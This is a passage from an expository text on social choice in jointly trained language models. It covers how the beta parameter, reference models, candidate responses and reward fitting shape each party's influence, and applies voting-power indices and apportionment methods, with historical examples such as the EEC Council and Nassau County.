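| 52% | 52% | 69.0% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |

At a beta of 1, users see each response about as often as the comparisons favour it, so weights proportional to data volume produce proportional behaviour. At 0.01, the same weights produce behaviour very close to majority rule. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose a beta between 0.01 and 0.1.

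Beta therefore also determines how much an argument about weights matters. Suppose new weights cut the support for the considerations from 52 to 48 percent. At a beta of 1, users would see that response slightly less often. At 0.01, they would go from seeing it almost every time to almost never seeing it.

With three responses, even a beta of 1 does not give proportional results. In the medicine example, the combined response would appear about 58 percent of the time and the considerations about 30 percent, although parties that rank the considerations first hold 52 percent of the weight. The doctor response would make up the rest, although no party ranks it first. If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the results no longer reflect the size of the majority even with two responses, because a 52 percent share and a 100 percent share produce the same data.

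Slocum and colleagues propose a way to make two responses appear in proportion to their support even when the pull of the reference model is weak. They split the penalty into one part that keeps the policy close to the reference model and another that rewards variety, and set the strength of each separately. The right setting for variety makes the responses proportional. But in their experiments, quality began to fall as variety increased, and a setting between the usual one and full proportionality worked best.

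They suggest that noise may be one reason. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed with each other 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random. A low beta exaggerates the majority's lead, which filters out the minority's choices. This helps when those choices are mostly mistakes, but in a joint project it also filters out choices that parties made deliberately. A low beta is therefore easier to defend for questions of grammar than for questions of values, but an ordinary training run uses one beta for both.

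### Power over the reference model

Whoever supplies the reference model has influence that no table of weights shows. Suppose the reference model gives the considerations 1 percent of the time and the doctor response 99 percent. For the trained policy to give both equally often, the considerations must win 99 percent of the comparisons at a beta of 1, 61 percent at 0.1, and 51 percent at 0.01.

A high beta protects minorities from the majority, but it also limits how far any contributor can move the model away from the reference model. A project that wants proportional behaviour therefore has to care a great deal about where its reference model comes from, while a project with a low beta can mostly ignore this and focus on how to weight contributions.

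*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which the reference model strongly favours one response and the policy discards minority opinions. Its experiments found this collapse in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In theory, the problem persists when developers replace the usual penalty with others from the same mathematical family. If the reference model never gives a particular response, the policy can't learn to give it, however many comparisons are used in training.

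### Power over the candidate responses

Someone also has to decide which responses people compare. In most projects a language model writes the responses, so whoever picks that model and filters its output makes this decision. That person can change the result without supplying any comparisons.

In the medicine question with its original two responses, the considerations lead the doctor response by 52 to 48. Adding a copy of the doctor response with one clumsy sentence at the end reverses the result, although nobody changes their mind about the original two. Everyone likes the copy slightly less than the original. A and E rank the considerations first, then the original doctor response, then the copy. B, C and D rank the original first, then the copy, then the considerations. The considerations still score 52, but the original doctor response now wins with 74 because it beats its copy every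 time.

These are the same scores that the combined response produced, so the Borda count cannot be used to distinguish a compromise that every party can accept from a trick that pads the list with a weak copy.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward fitting is vulnerable to near-duplicates, and demonstrated it with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art overtook it when the team added near-duplicates.

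To fix this, they weight each response by how different it is from the others. If every possible response is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, a response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates therefore split one region between them. With these weights, the added copies hardly changed the scores for Paris.

Procaccia and colleagues built the experiment to show the problem and do not claim to know how common it is in practice. Their remedy still requires somebody to define the space and the measure of similarity, as Halpern and colleagues point out, and whoever does so gains some power. The parties may want to argue about technical choices such as whether "see a doctor" and "see a doctor today" count as nearly the same response.

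How often each response appears in the comparisons also affects which one wins. In the earlier example with the considerations, the combined response and the doctor response, suppose that the developers draw both members of each pair independently. A response's Borda score is then its average result against a random draw, so frequent rivals count for more. If the considerations and the combined response are equally common, the combined response wins when the doctor response, which cannot win in either case, makes up more than 4 percent of the draws. Below 4 percent, the considerations win.

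Stanford notes that real annotation may oversample some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, and that different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. The parties' weights then vary by pair as well as by subject. A party that can choose which pairs to judge could concentrate on those where its favourite does well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as one of the ways contributors can shape the result.

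### How much bad sampling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated how badly a population can fare under these rules. In their model, each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response and, when comparing two, usually chooses the one that benefits them more. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any allowed policy could achieve to the average benefit the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the benefit they could have had.

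Suppose people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, and developers draw the pairs independently and apply no penalty for departing from the reference model. The bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove then limit the distortion of standard training to about 5.5. The limit for an alternative called Nash learning is about 2.3, and no method can guarantee less if each person supplies only one comparison and there are many responses.

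The penalty can make standard training far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses: a favourite that a large majority loves, a tolerable one that the same majority mildly likes, and a niche one that only a tiny minority loves. Almost all the comparisons involve the favourite, so the tolerable and niche responses are rarely compared with each other. Because the minority loves the niche response, it beats the favourite slightly more often than the tolerable one does, and so gets a higher score than the tolerable one.

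This matters because the reference model almost never gives the favourite, and the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. That leaves the policy with the tolerable and the niche response, and it gives the niche one. The distortion in such cases can grow exponentially as people's choices become more consistent. If the developers do not draw the two members of each pair independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

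A real project is unlikely to meet these worst cases exactly. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad standard training can be when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, a setup that would rule out the mismatch in their example. Still, a project can reduce the danger with little effort by comparing responses that its policy is likely to give.

Nash learning avoids the problem because it does not reduce the comparisons to one score per response. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other allowed policy. But without a penalty, a party with more than half the weight always gets its favourite response, however many responses there are, because that favourite beats every rival. Nash learning therefore makes it easier for a large party to become a dictator, although it has the better guarantee for the average person.

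### When everyone agrees and still loses

The Borda theorem lets each response have its own score. A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, and this can break even the most basic promise of a voting rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that describe each response by a list of features and add the features up with fitted weights. They tested two requirements:

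- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can express that ranking, the model produces it.

The Borda count meets the first requirement but not the second, as the example with X, Y and Z shows. Ge and colleagues proved that standard fitting with shared features can violate both, even when every pair is compared equally often. The fit uses one set of feature weights for all the comparisons and favours the features that reduce the total loss most, so it can reverse a unanimous preference that depends on other features.

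All five parties could therefore prefer one response while the model scores another higher. Changing how much weight each party gets would not necessarily prevent this, since they already agree. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the unanimity result to richer kinds of reward model.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both requirements. It builds a ranking from the top down according to how many rivals each response beats, and never places a response above one that everyone prefers to it. Because the rule counts majorities, a party with more than half the weight would largely control the ranking. Under standard fitting, such a party may not control the ranking, but even a preference shared by all the parties may not prevail.

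## Voting power: measuring who decides

When a prompt has two responses, beta is low and each party holds a single view, the trained model follows weighted majority rule. Under this rule, a party's weight is a poor guide to its influence. Researchers who study councils and shareholder meetings have known this since the 1940s. They measure influence as voting power, which is the probability that a party's preference changes the outcome, under a stated assumption about how the others vote.

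### Counting the divisions in which a party decides

Lionel Penrose proposed the first such measure in 1946. The American jurist John Banzhaf, who had not heard of it, reinvented it in 1965, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, recount. To calculate the Penrose–Banzhaf index of a party, take every way in which the other parties could divide between the two responses, and count the divisions in which the party's own choice settles the result. With n parties,

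power = (divisions of the others in which the party decides) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

This is the probability that the party decides if every other party picks a response by tossing a fair coin.

In the five-party example, A has 48 percent of the weight under data-proportional weighting. The other four parties can divide for or against a response in 16 ways. If none of them favours the response, it loses even with A's support. If all four favour it, their 52 percent is enough without A. A decides the outcome in the remaining 14 divisions.

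B decides the outcome in only two of the ways the other four can divide. If only A favours a response, B's support raises the total behind it from 48 to 72 percent. If C, D and E favour a response and A does not, B raises the total from 28 to 52 percent. In every other division, the response wins or loses whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to C, D and E.

| Party | Weight | Decides when the response's other supporters are | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
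|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | any one, two or three of B, C, D and E | 14/16 | 0.6 |
| B | 24% | A alone; or C, D and E | 2/16 | 0.1 |
| C | 16% | A alone; or B, D and E | 2/16 | 0.1 |
| D | 8% | A alone; or B, C and E | 2/16 | 0.1 |
| E | 4% | A alone; or B, C and D | 2/16 | 0.1 |

B supplies six times as many comparisons as E but has no more power. A can win with any one partner, while the other four can win without A only if they all agree, so B's support matters no more than that of C, D or E. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, describes a company with the same structure, whose shareholders own 42, 40, 9 and 9 percent. The shareholder with 40 percent has exactly as much power as each shareholder with 9 percent.

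Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would produce the same winner as the real weights in every possible division. B and E could therefore renegotiate their shares without affecting the result of any two-response question. If the other volumes stay the same, nobody's power changes as long as A supplies between 440,000 and 520,000 comparisons. Above 520,000, A is a dictator. Below 440,000, B, C and D together outweigh A and E together, and E becomes a null party.

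The power figures need not add up to 1, because a division can have several decisive parties or none. Some writers divide each figure by the total, which here gives A 63.6 percent and the others 9.1 percent each. Felsenthal and Machover warn against using these relative figures to compare different rules. Each of three equal voters has a third of the total power under both majority rule and unanimity, but a voter's probability of being decisive is one half under majority rule and one quarter under unanimity.

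### Counting orders of support

The second widely used measure is the Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* describes it as a count of "orders of support". Suppose the parties back a response one after another, in random order. The party that lifts the total above half is pivotal, and a party's index is its probability of being pivotal.

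The five parties can line up in 120 orders. A is pivotal unless it comes first or last, so its index is 3/5. B is pivotal in second place if A comes first, and in fourth place if A comes last. Each case occurs in 6 of the 120 orders, so B's index is 12/120, or 0.1. Like Penrose–Banzhaf, the general formula for n parties adds up the divisions in which a party decides, but it gives a division with s other supporters the weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!.

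The index came from the theory of games in which the winners divide a prize, and it was meant to estimate each player's expected share. Felsenthal and Machover call this P-power and distinguish it from I-power, which is influence over the group's decision. In a jointly trained model, there is no prize for the winners to divide. Everyone who uses the model gets the same response, including the parties that opposed it, so the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which measures I-power, fits better.

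*The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2021) interprets Shapley–Shubik without a prize, as the probability that a voter decides the outcome when voters' preferences are positively correlated. Suppose a response has an unknown general appeal p, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each party favours it with probability p. The other four parties then all agree two times in five, compared with one time in eight under coin tossing. A makes no difference when they all agree, so its power is 0.6. It was 0.875 under coin tossing, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption about agreement among the parties.

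### Votes that never count

Under the voting weights used from 1958 in the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers, Luxembourg, a founding member, could not change the result of a qualified majority decision. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the other countries had cast exactly 11 votes in favor. That was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Felsenthal and Machover calculate a power of 5/16 for each of the three large countries, 3/16 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

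A small change to the rule gave Luxembourg some influence. For certain decisions of the European Coal and Steel Community, the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* used the same weights but required the twelve votes to come from at least four members. France, Germany and Italy had twelve votes together but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. The other five countries can split into for and against in 32 ways, and Luxembourg's vote decides the outcome in only one of them, when those three vote for and the other two against. Its voting power is therefore 1/32.

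New members usually dilute the power of old ones, yet Luxembourg gained power when the European Community and later the Union grew in 1973, 1981 and 1995. Felsenthal and Machover attribute this mostly to blunders in allocating voting weights. Under the 1981 rule, Luxembourg had 2 votes and Denmark and Ireland had 3 each, but all three had exactly the same power.

Banzhaf's 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, dealt with the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, where each district had votes in proportion to its population. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* gives the figures: 31 votes for each of two Hempstead seats, 28 for Oyster Bay, 21 for North Hempstead, and 2 each for Long Beach and Glen Cove. A majority was 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, while one of them with all three smaller members had at most 56. The three largest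 therefore had a power of one half each. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove had none, even though North Hempstead had 21 votes.

The county kept weighted voting for nearly three more decades. Its charter had at one point barred the supervisors of Hempstead, where most residents lived, from casting a majority of the votes. An opinion quoted in the New York Supreme Court's *Franklin v. Krause* (1972) criticised the inequality this created. According to Nassau County's *History*, a federal judge ruled the board unconstitutional on 14 April 1993 because it did not represent one person, one vote.

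The courts, however, did not adopt Banzhaf's measure as their test. When the US Supreme Court struck down New York City's Board of Estimate in 1989, it refused to replace its usual comparison of populations with what it called the "theoretical Banzhaf Index".

### Power with three or more responses

Both indices assume two options. *Influence in Weighted Committees* extends Penrose–Banzhaf to any number of options. The new index assumes that each voter ranks all the options and that every combination of rankings is equally likely. It counts how often the winner changes when one voter's ranking is replaced with each of the other possible rankings, then divides by the count for a dictator. A dictator therefore scores 1, and a voter who can never change the winner scores 0. With three options there are six rankings, so a voter's ranking can change in five ways. Four of them put a different option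 first, so a dictator would change the winner in four cases out of five. With two options, the new index equals Penrose–Banzhaf.

The paper's main example is a hiring committee with groups of 6, 5 and 3 members, each of which votes together. Suppose the first group ranks the candidates b, c, a, the second a, b, c, and the third c, b, a. Under the Borda count, b wins with 20 points, against 12 for c and 10 for a. Each group could change its ranking in five ways. Four of the first group's changes would produce a different winner, three of the second group's would, and none of the third's would. Repeating this count for all 216 combinations of rankings gives the Borda figures below.

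| Voting rule | Group of 6 | Group of 5 | Group of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, two candidates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Borda, three candidates | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Plurality, three candidates | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Copeland, three candidates | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With two candidates, any two groups that agree can outvote the third, so all three have equal power. Adding a third candidate makes their power unequal under the Borda count, because each extra member gives a group more points to award. Under plurality, where each group names only its favourite, the largest group gains because the other two can split their votes. The Copeland rule keeps all three groups equal because it uses only the majority winner of each pair of candidates.

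Reward models fitted to pooled comparisons follow the Borda count, so the same calculation is worth doing for the five parties. Their rankings can combine in 7,776 ways. Alphabetical order breaks ties, as in the committee example.

| Party | Weight | Two responses | Three, Borda | Three, Copeland | Three, plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| B | 24% | 0.125 | 0.285 | 0.149 | 0.074 |
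| C | 16% | 0.125 | 0.246 | 0.149 | 0.074 |
| D | 8% | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.074 |
| E | 4% | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.149 | 0.049 |

When a third response is added, B's extra data gives it four times E's power. If the developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the reward model follows the Copeland rule instead, and B falls back to E's level. Most people would take this data preparation step for noise reduction, but it doubles E's power and nearly halves B's. A remains close to a dictator under every rule.

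*Influence in Weighted Committees* also covers the choice of a managing director at the International Monetary Fund, whose Executive Board has 24 members with unequal votes. The United States has 16.5 percent of the votes and Japan has 6.1 percent. With three candidates and the Copeland rule, the United States has an influence of 0.68 and Japan has 0.22. The United States therefore has 2.7 times Japan's votes and about 3.1 times its influence, so votes and influence match far more closely than in the five-party example.

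### When power approaches weight

In 1952 Penrose suggested that the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows, provided that a decision needs half the total weight and no voter's weight is too large. Penrose did not prove this, and it is false in general. Ines Lindner and Moshé Machover proved a restricted version in 2004. As Kurz states it, the weights must come from a fixed, finite list of whole numbers with no common factor, and the voters with each weight must together keep some minimum share of the total weight as the group grows.

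In the US Electoral College, voting power is close to vote share. *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed* (Lindner, 2008) treats each state and the District of Columbia as one voter. California has 10.2 percent of the votes and 11.4 percent of the total Penrose–Banzhaf power, and a state with three votes has 0.56 percent of the votes and 0.55 percent of the power. Lindner expects power to stay close to vote share when there are many voters and the largest weight is not too many times the smallest, and regards exceptions as contrived.

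Five parties with one member at 48 percent fall far short of these conditions. The theorem requires many voters of each size, so that the others' combined weight can take almost any value near the halfway mark. A party with twice the weight then decides the outcome about twice as often. With four other parties, there are only 16 possible totals, and B decides the outcome at no more of them than E does, despite its larger weight. A consortium like the 49-hospital federation, whose largest member has 5.5 percent of the stays, probably comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

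Having many voters is not enough, though. In one of Kurz's counterexamples, a single large voter faces many tiny ones. In preference training, this could be one company that supplies 20,000 comparisons and two million users who supply one each, all counted as separate parties. The company has about 1 percent of the weight. If the users choose independently, their choices nearly cancel out, and the typical gap between the two sides is only about 1,400 comparisons. The company then decides the outcome almost every time, so it has almost all of the power.

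Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the same company would have only about 1 percent of the power, because the users would tend to vote the same way and outvote it. Kurz cites Abraham Neyman's theorem that this index approaches the voters' weights whenever the largest weight is small and the threshold is not near 0 or 100 percent. A large firm among many small contributors can therefore be powerful or negligible, depending on how much those contributors think alike.

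### Divided parties

The calculations so far treat each party as a bloc whose comparisons all favor the same side. Real parties contain people who disagree, and pooled training counts their comparisons separately.

If A's comparisons split 60 to 40 on some question, 28.8 of its 48 percentage points support one response and 19.2 support the other, so A adds a net 9.6 points to its preferred side. If B is united, it adds all 24 of its points. A would need a 75 to 25 split to match B.

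With A at 9.6 and the others united, B decides in 12 of the 16 divisions counted by the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, while A, C and D each decide in 4 and E in none. A loses most of its power through internal disagreement, though its volume is unchanged. E also loses power. When A was united, E could decide the outcome between A and the rest, but now the totals are never close enough for 4 points to matter.

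Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, apply the same idea of net support to elections. If a party wins a district by 51 percent to 49, its representative speaks for a net 2 percent of the voters, yet under a winner-take-all rule the representative carries the district's whole weight.

Joint training can treat each party as a bloc or pool everyone's comparisons. If each party first reduces its own comparisons to one majority choice per pair and then submits that choice with its full weight, A is a bloc again and contributes 48 points, however divided its people are. This protects A's power but ignores the 40 percent inside A who disagreed. Under pooling, those people still count, and they may win alongside B.

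### Parties that tend to agree

The coin-tossing model also assumes that the parties' preferences are independent of each other. Gelman and colleagues tested this assumption for individual voters. If people voted independently, their choices would cancel out in large electorates, and the percentage margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of −0.5. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent across the states was −0.16. Results for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe were also much closer to no relationship between margin and number of voters than to the square-root prediction.

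In a simulation, the team removed national swings from the presidential results, then broke up regional patterns by randomly reassigning congressional districts to states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what independence predicts. This suggests that the original exponent differed because voters had shifted together, both within regions and across the country.

These are citizens, not companies or hospitals, but parties to a joint model also have reasons to agree. They may share a language or a legal system, or hire annotators through the same firm.

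Suppose B sides with A 90 percent of the time, while C, D and E still choose independently. The table gives each party's probability of deciding and its probability of getting the response it prefers.

| Party | Decides, all independent | Decides, B usually with A | Gets its way, all independent | Gets its way, B usually with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 56.3% | 91.3% |
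| C, D and E (each) | 12.5% | 2.5% | 56.3% | 51.3% |

C decides the outcome only when B, D and E all oppose A, and B now rarely opposes A. B's loyalty to A therefore reduces the power of C, D and E by four fifths, even though the weights haven't changed. B's own power stays at 12.5 percent because it depends on how the others vote.

If B, C and D always vote together, E has as much power as A, despite holding only 4 percent of the data. The bloc's 48 percent equals A's, so E decides whenever the two differ, which is half the time. Felsenthal and Machover stress that one cannot find a bloc's power by adding up its members' separate figures. B, C and D have a total of 0.375 as separate parties but 0.5 as a bloc. In the 1958 Council, a bloc of France, Germany and Belgium would have had a power of 0.75, less than the 0.8125 total of their separate figures.

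### Power and getting one's way

B gets its preferred response 91 percent of the time in the example above, but mostly by agreeing with A. If B changed its mind, the model would usually go on doing what A wanted. Penrose separated the two ideas with a simple formula. When all voters choose independently by coin toss, a voter with power ψ is on the winning side with probability

r = (1 + ψ) / 2

A null party, whose vote never changes the outcome, still gets its way half the time. Luxembourg was a null party in 1958 and was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions, while France was on the winning side in 42. Felsenthal and Machover say that r, the proportion of divisions in which a voter is on the winning side, mixes luck with influence, and that Penrose's measure removes the luck.

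A party deciding whether to join a project may reasonably care more about getting its way than about power. A small hospital whose clinical views match those of the largest one will like the joint model, but it needs power to protect itself if the large hospital later adopts a different view. A project that reports how often each party's annotators approve of the model's responses measures success rather than power, so a high score for E does not show that E's data had any effect.

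### What beta does to influence

All these indices treat the outcome as one response or the other. With a high beta, the policy gives both responses, in proportions that depend on the size of each side. A party can then change the outcome slightly, and the natural measure of its power is how much a response's frequency changes when the party switches sides.

The next table shows the average movement over all 16 ways of dividing the other parties, for two responses that the reference model gives equally often.

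| Party | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 points | 86 points | 87.5 points |
| B | 24 points | 14 points | 12.5 points |
| C | 16 points | 14 points | 12.5 points |
| D | 8 points | 11 points | 12.5 points |
| E | 4 points | 6 points | 12.5 points |

When beta is 1, the policy gives each response as often as the comparisons favour it. If B switches, 24 percent of the comparisons move from one response to the other, so the frequency changes by 24 percentage points whatever the others do. Influence then equals weight, and B has six times as much influence as E. When beta is 0.01, the policy almost always gives the majority's response, and the changes in frequency match the Penrose–Banzhaf index.

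At a beta of 0.1, within the range that developers typically use, B has somewhat more influence than E but far less than six times as much, and A's influence is already close to its maximum. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles A's influence, raises D's and E's slightly, and lowers B's by ten points. Beta controls distance from the reference model, so few people would expect it to redistribute power among contributors this way.

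### Is power worth measuring in advance?

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure does not account for what the parties want, and critics say this makes it useless. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that it leaves out the real preferences of European governments and the bargaining that precedes a vote. The economist Max Albert attacked the principle it is based on, that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them.

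Felsenthal and Machover reply to Albert that the principle leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities, whereas a council with a known number of members has a finite list of divisions. They answer the political scientists that the index measures the influence that the rules alone confer, and does not describe or predict how a particular council votes. They compare this to equality before the law, which is meaningful even though equal rights do not guarantee equal results. In their view, whoever designs a rule must set aside today's alliances, because the rule will outlast them. They add that over the long run, when neither the future issues nor the future alliances are known, treating all divisions as equally likely is the best available estimate.

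Dennis Leech, in *The utility of the voting power approach*, also defended the method against Albert as a general way to learn how a voting system behaves by analysing its outcomes. Gelman and colleagues quote another of Leech's arguments, that every combination of choices should be counted, however unlikely, because each voter has the right to choose either way.

Gelman and colleagues accept that voting rules should not depend on temporary political patterns, but they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can treat every voter alike and still have neighbours agree more often than strangers. If such agreement appears in every system anyone has examined, a designer who ignores it will misjudge the voting rule.

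In joint training, the case for using the index is strongest at the start, when the partners set weights without knowing which questions will divide them. It can expose a structural fault, such as a null party or a near-dictator, before anyone has supplied data. Once the parties have supplied their comparisons, the project no longer has to assume that they vote as if by coin toss. It can take the prompts on which the parties disagree, reverse one party's comparisons in the data, refit the reward model and count how many top-ranked responses change. This test would capture the combined effect of divisions within parties, alliances between them and uneven coverage of subjects, though only for the prompts in the dataset and the parties' current preferences.

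## Apportionment: dividing a fixed number of places

Weights can take any value, but a joint project must allocate some things in whole numbers. If eight people write the annotation guidelines, E's 4 percent of the data entitles it to about a third of a place. Apportionment theory studies how to turn such fractions into whole numbers. Most of its methods come from two centuries of argument over seats in the US House of Representatives, and the choice of method can decide whether a small party gets a seat.

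A party's exact share is its proportion of the total volume multiplied by the number of places. For eight places, the exact shares are 3.84 for A, 1.92 for B, 1.28 for C, 0.64 for D and 0.32 for E.

### Where rounding matters

The most obvious places to divide are seats on an annotator panel or a drafting committee. A server may also have room for only a few parties in each training round. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, each round drew five of the 40 clients. Or a project might divide its prompts into blocks and let one party choose the preferred responses in each block.

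Rounding hardly matters for the comparisons themselves. If the project keeps only 100,000 of its million comparisons, rounding changes a party's count by less than one comparison, or 0.001 percent of the total.

Random selection also avoids the problem if it happens often enough. Suppose a server fills eight slots each round by drawing parties with probabilities proportional to their volumes. Over 1,000 rounds, E can expect 320 of the 8,000 slots and will usually get between 285 and 355. The server should then give the selected updates equal weight, because weighting them by volume would count volume twice.

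A lottery works much less well for a panel that sits only once. With eight independent draws, A gets five or more seats 32 percent of the time, and E gets none 72 percent of the time.

The project can sometimes avoid rounding by choosing a suitable number of places, but this works only until the parties' data volumes change. With 25 places, the five parties get exactly 12, 6, 4, 2 and 1.

### Five ways to fill eight places

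Rounding each exact share to the nearest whole number happens to work here, since 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0 add up to eight, but the rounded shares often do not add up to the number of places. If three equal parties compete for one place, each has an exact share of one third, which rounds to zero and leaves the place empty.

Hamilton's method, also called the method of largest remainders, first rounds every exact share down. That gives A three places and B and C one each, leaving three places. These go to B, A and D, which have the largest remainders (0.92, 0.84 and 0.64). The result is 4-2-1-1-0. Peters (2025) notes in *COMSOC Lecture 4* that this method minimises the total distance between places and exact shares.

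The other four are divisor methods. They set a price for a place, called the divisor, in comparisons. Each party's volume divided by that price gives a quotient, which the method rounds to a whole number. If the places add up to more than eight, the price goes up, and if they add up to fewer, it comes down. The methods differ only in how they round:

- Jefferson's method rounds every quotient down.
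- Webster's method rounds to the nearest whole number.
- Adams's method rounds every quotient up.
- The Huntington–Hill method rounds a quotient between k and k + 1 up if it exceeds √(k(k + 1)). The thresholds are 0, 1.41, 2.45, 3.46 and so on.

The table shows a price that works for each method, with the quotients and the places they produce.

| Party | Hamilton (exact share) | Jefferson (90,000) | Webster (125,000) | Huntington–Hill (150,000) | Adams (200,000) |
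|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.84 → 4 | 5.33 → 5 | 3.84 → 4 | 3.20 → 3 | 2.40 → 3 |
| B | 1.92 → 2 | 2.67 → 2 | 1.92 → 2 | 1.60 → 2 | 1.20 → 2 |
| C | 1.28 → 1 | 1.78 → 1 | 1.28 → 1 | 1.07 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 |
| D | 0.64 → 1 | 0.89 → 0 | 0.64 → 1 | 0.53 → 1 | 0.40 → 1 |
| E | 0.32 → 0 | 0.44 → 0 | 0.32 → 0 | 0.27 → 1 | 0.20 → 1 |

Jefferson's method gives A five of the eight places, a majority of the panel, although A supplied less than half the data. An extra place does not always add voting power, but here it makes A a dictator on any question the panel settles by majority. Rounding down takes away a much larger share of a small party's claim than of a large party's. D loses its whole quotient of 0.89, while A loses 0.33 out of 5.33.

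Adams's method has the opposite bias. Both it and Huntington–Hill give every party at least one place, however little data that party supplies, as long as there are at least as many places as parties.

The American mathematician Edward Huntington defended the Huntington–Hill method with a test that compares parties two at a time. If moving a place from one party to the other would reduce the inequality between them, the place should move. The result depends on how inequality is measured. Under the Webster allocation, A has 0.83 places per 100,000 comparisons and E has none, a difference of 0.83. Moving one place from A to E would leave them with 0.63 and 2.5, a difference of 1.88, so A keeps the place. Huntington preferred relative differences, which divide the gap by the smaller figure. Because E's figure is zero, the relative difference is infinite, and any transfer that gives E a place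 and leaves the other party with at least one reduces the inequality.

Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, list several other such tests, each of which leads to a different method. They conclude that the choice among them depends on which measure one prefers, and suggest judging methods by their behaviour instead.

### How a party can lose a place for no good reason

One natural requirement is that a method stay within exact shares, which means that every party gets its exact share rounded down or up. A's exact share is 3.84, so it should get three or four places. Hamilton's method always meets this requirement, but Jefferson's method violates it here by giving A five places.

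Hamilton's method has other faults, which appear only when something changes, such as the total number of seats. In 1880 the chief clerk of the US Census Bureau used the method to calculate each state's seats for every House size from 275 to 350. He found that Alabama would have eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300. Losing a seat because the total has grown is now called the Alabama paradox.

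It does not occur with the five parties' usual volumes, but a small adjustment produces it. Suppose A and C each supply 5,000 fewer comparisons and B supplies 10,000 more. The project uses Hamilton's method to fill a panel of five, then finds money for a sixth member.

| Party | Comparisons | Exact share of 5 | Places | Exact share of 6 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 475,000 | 2.375 | 2 | 2.85 | 3 |
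| B | 250,000 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
| C | 155,000 | 0.775 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| D | 80,000 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| E | 40,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

D loses its only seat because the panel grew. A larger panel raises every exact share in proportion to volume. The fractional parts of A's and B's shares therefore rise by 0.475 and 0.25, while D's rises by only 0.08, and both overtake D's.

The population paradox is harder to defend against, since a project may keep its panel at one size for years but its data will keep changing. In 1900 Virginia lost a seat to Maine although Virginia's population was growing faster. The same can happen in joint training. With the usual volumes and a panel of six, Hamilton's method gives 3-1-1-1-0, with D just ahead of B for the last place. Then A finds 60,000 duplicates in its data and deletes them, D adds 1,000 comparisons, and B withdraws 1,000. The new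 exact shares are 2.68, 1.53, 1.02, 0.52 and 0.26, and the places become 3-2-1-0-0. D loses its place to B because of A's deletion, although D's data grew and B's shrank, and A keeps all three of its own places.

Adding a new member can cause the same kind of transfer. When Oklahoma joined the United States in 1907, Congress enlarged the House by the five seats Oklahoma was due, and Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from New York to Maine. Likewise, suppose a sixth party with 110,000 comparisons joins the usual five, and their panel grows from six places to seven to make room for it. The new party gets a place, but D loses its place to B.

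Divisor methods avoid these problems. A bigger panel means a lower divisor, which can only raise the quotients. How two parties divide the places they hold between them depends only on their own volumes. Under Webster's method, B and D start out tied for the sixth place because B has three times D's volume, and D's extra 1,000 comparisons then break the tie in D's favour.

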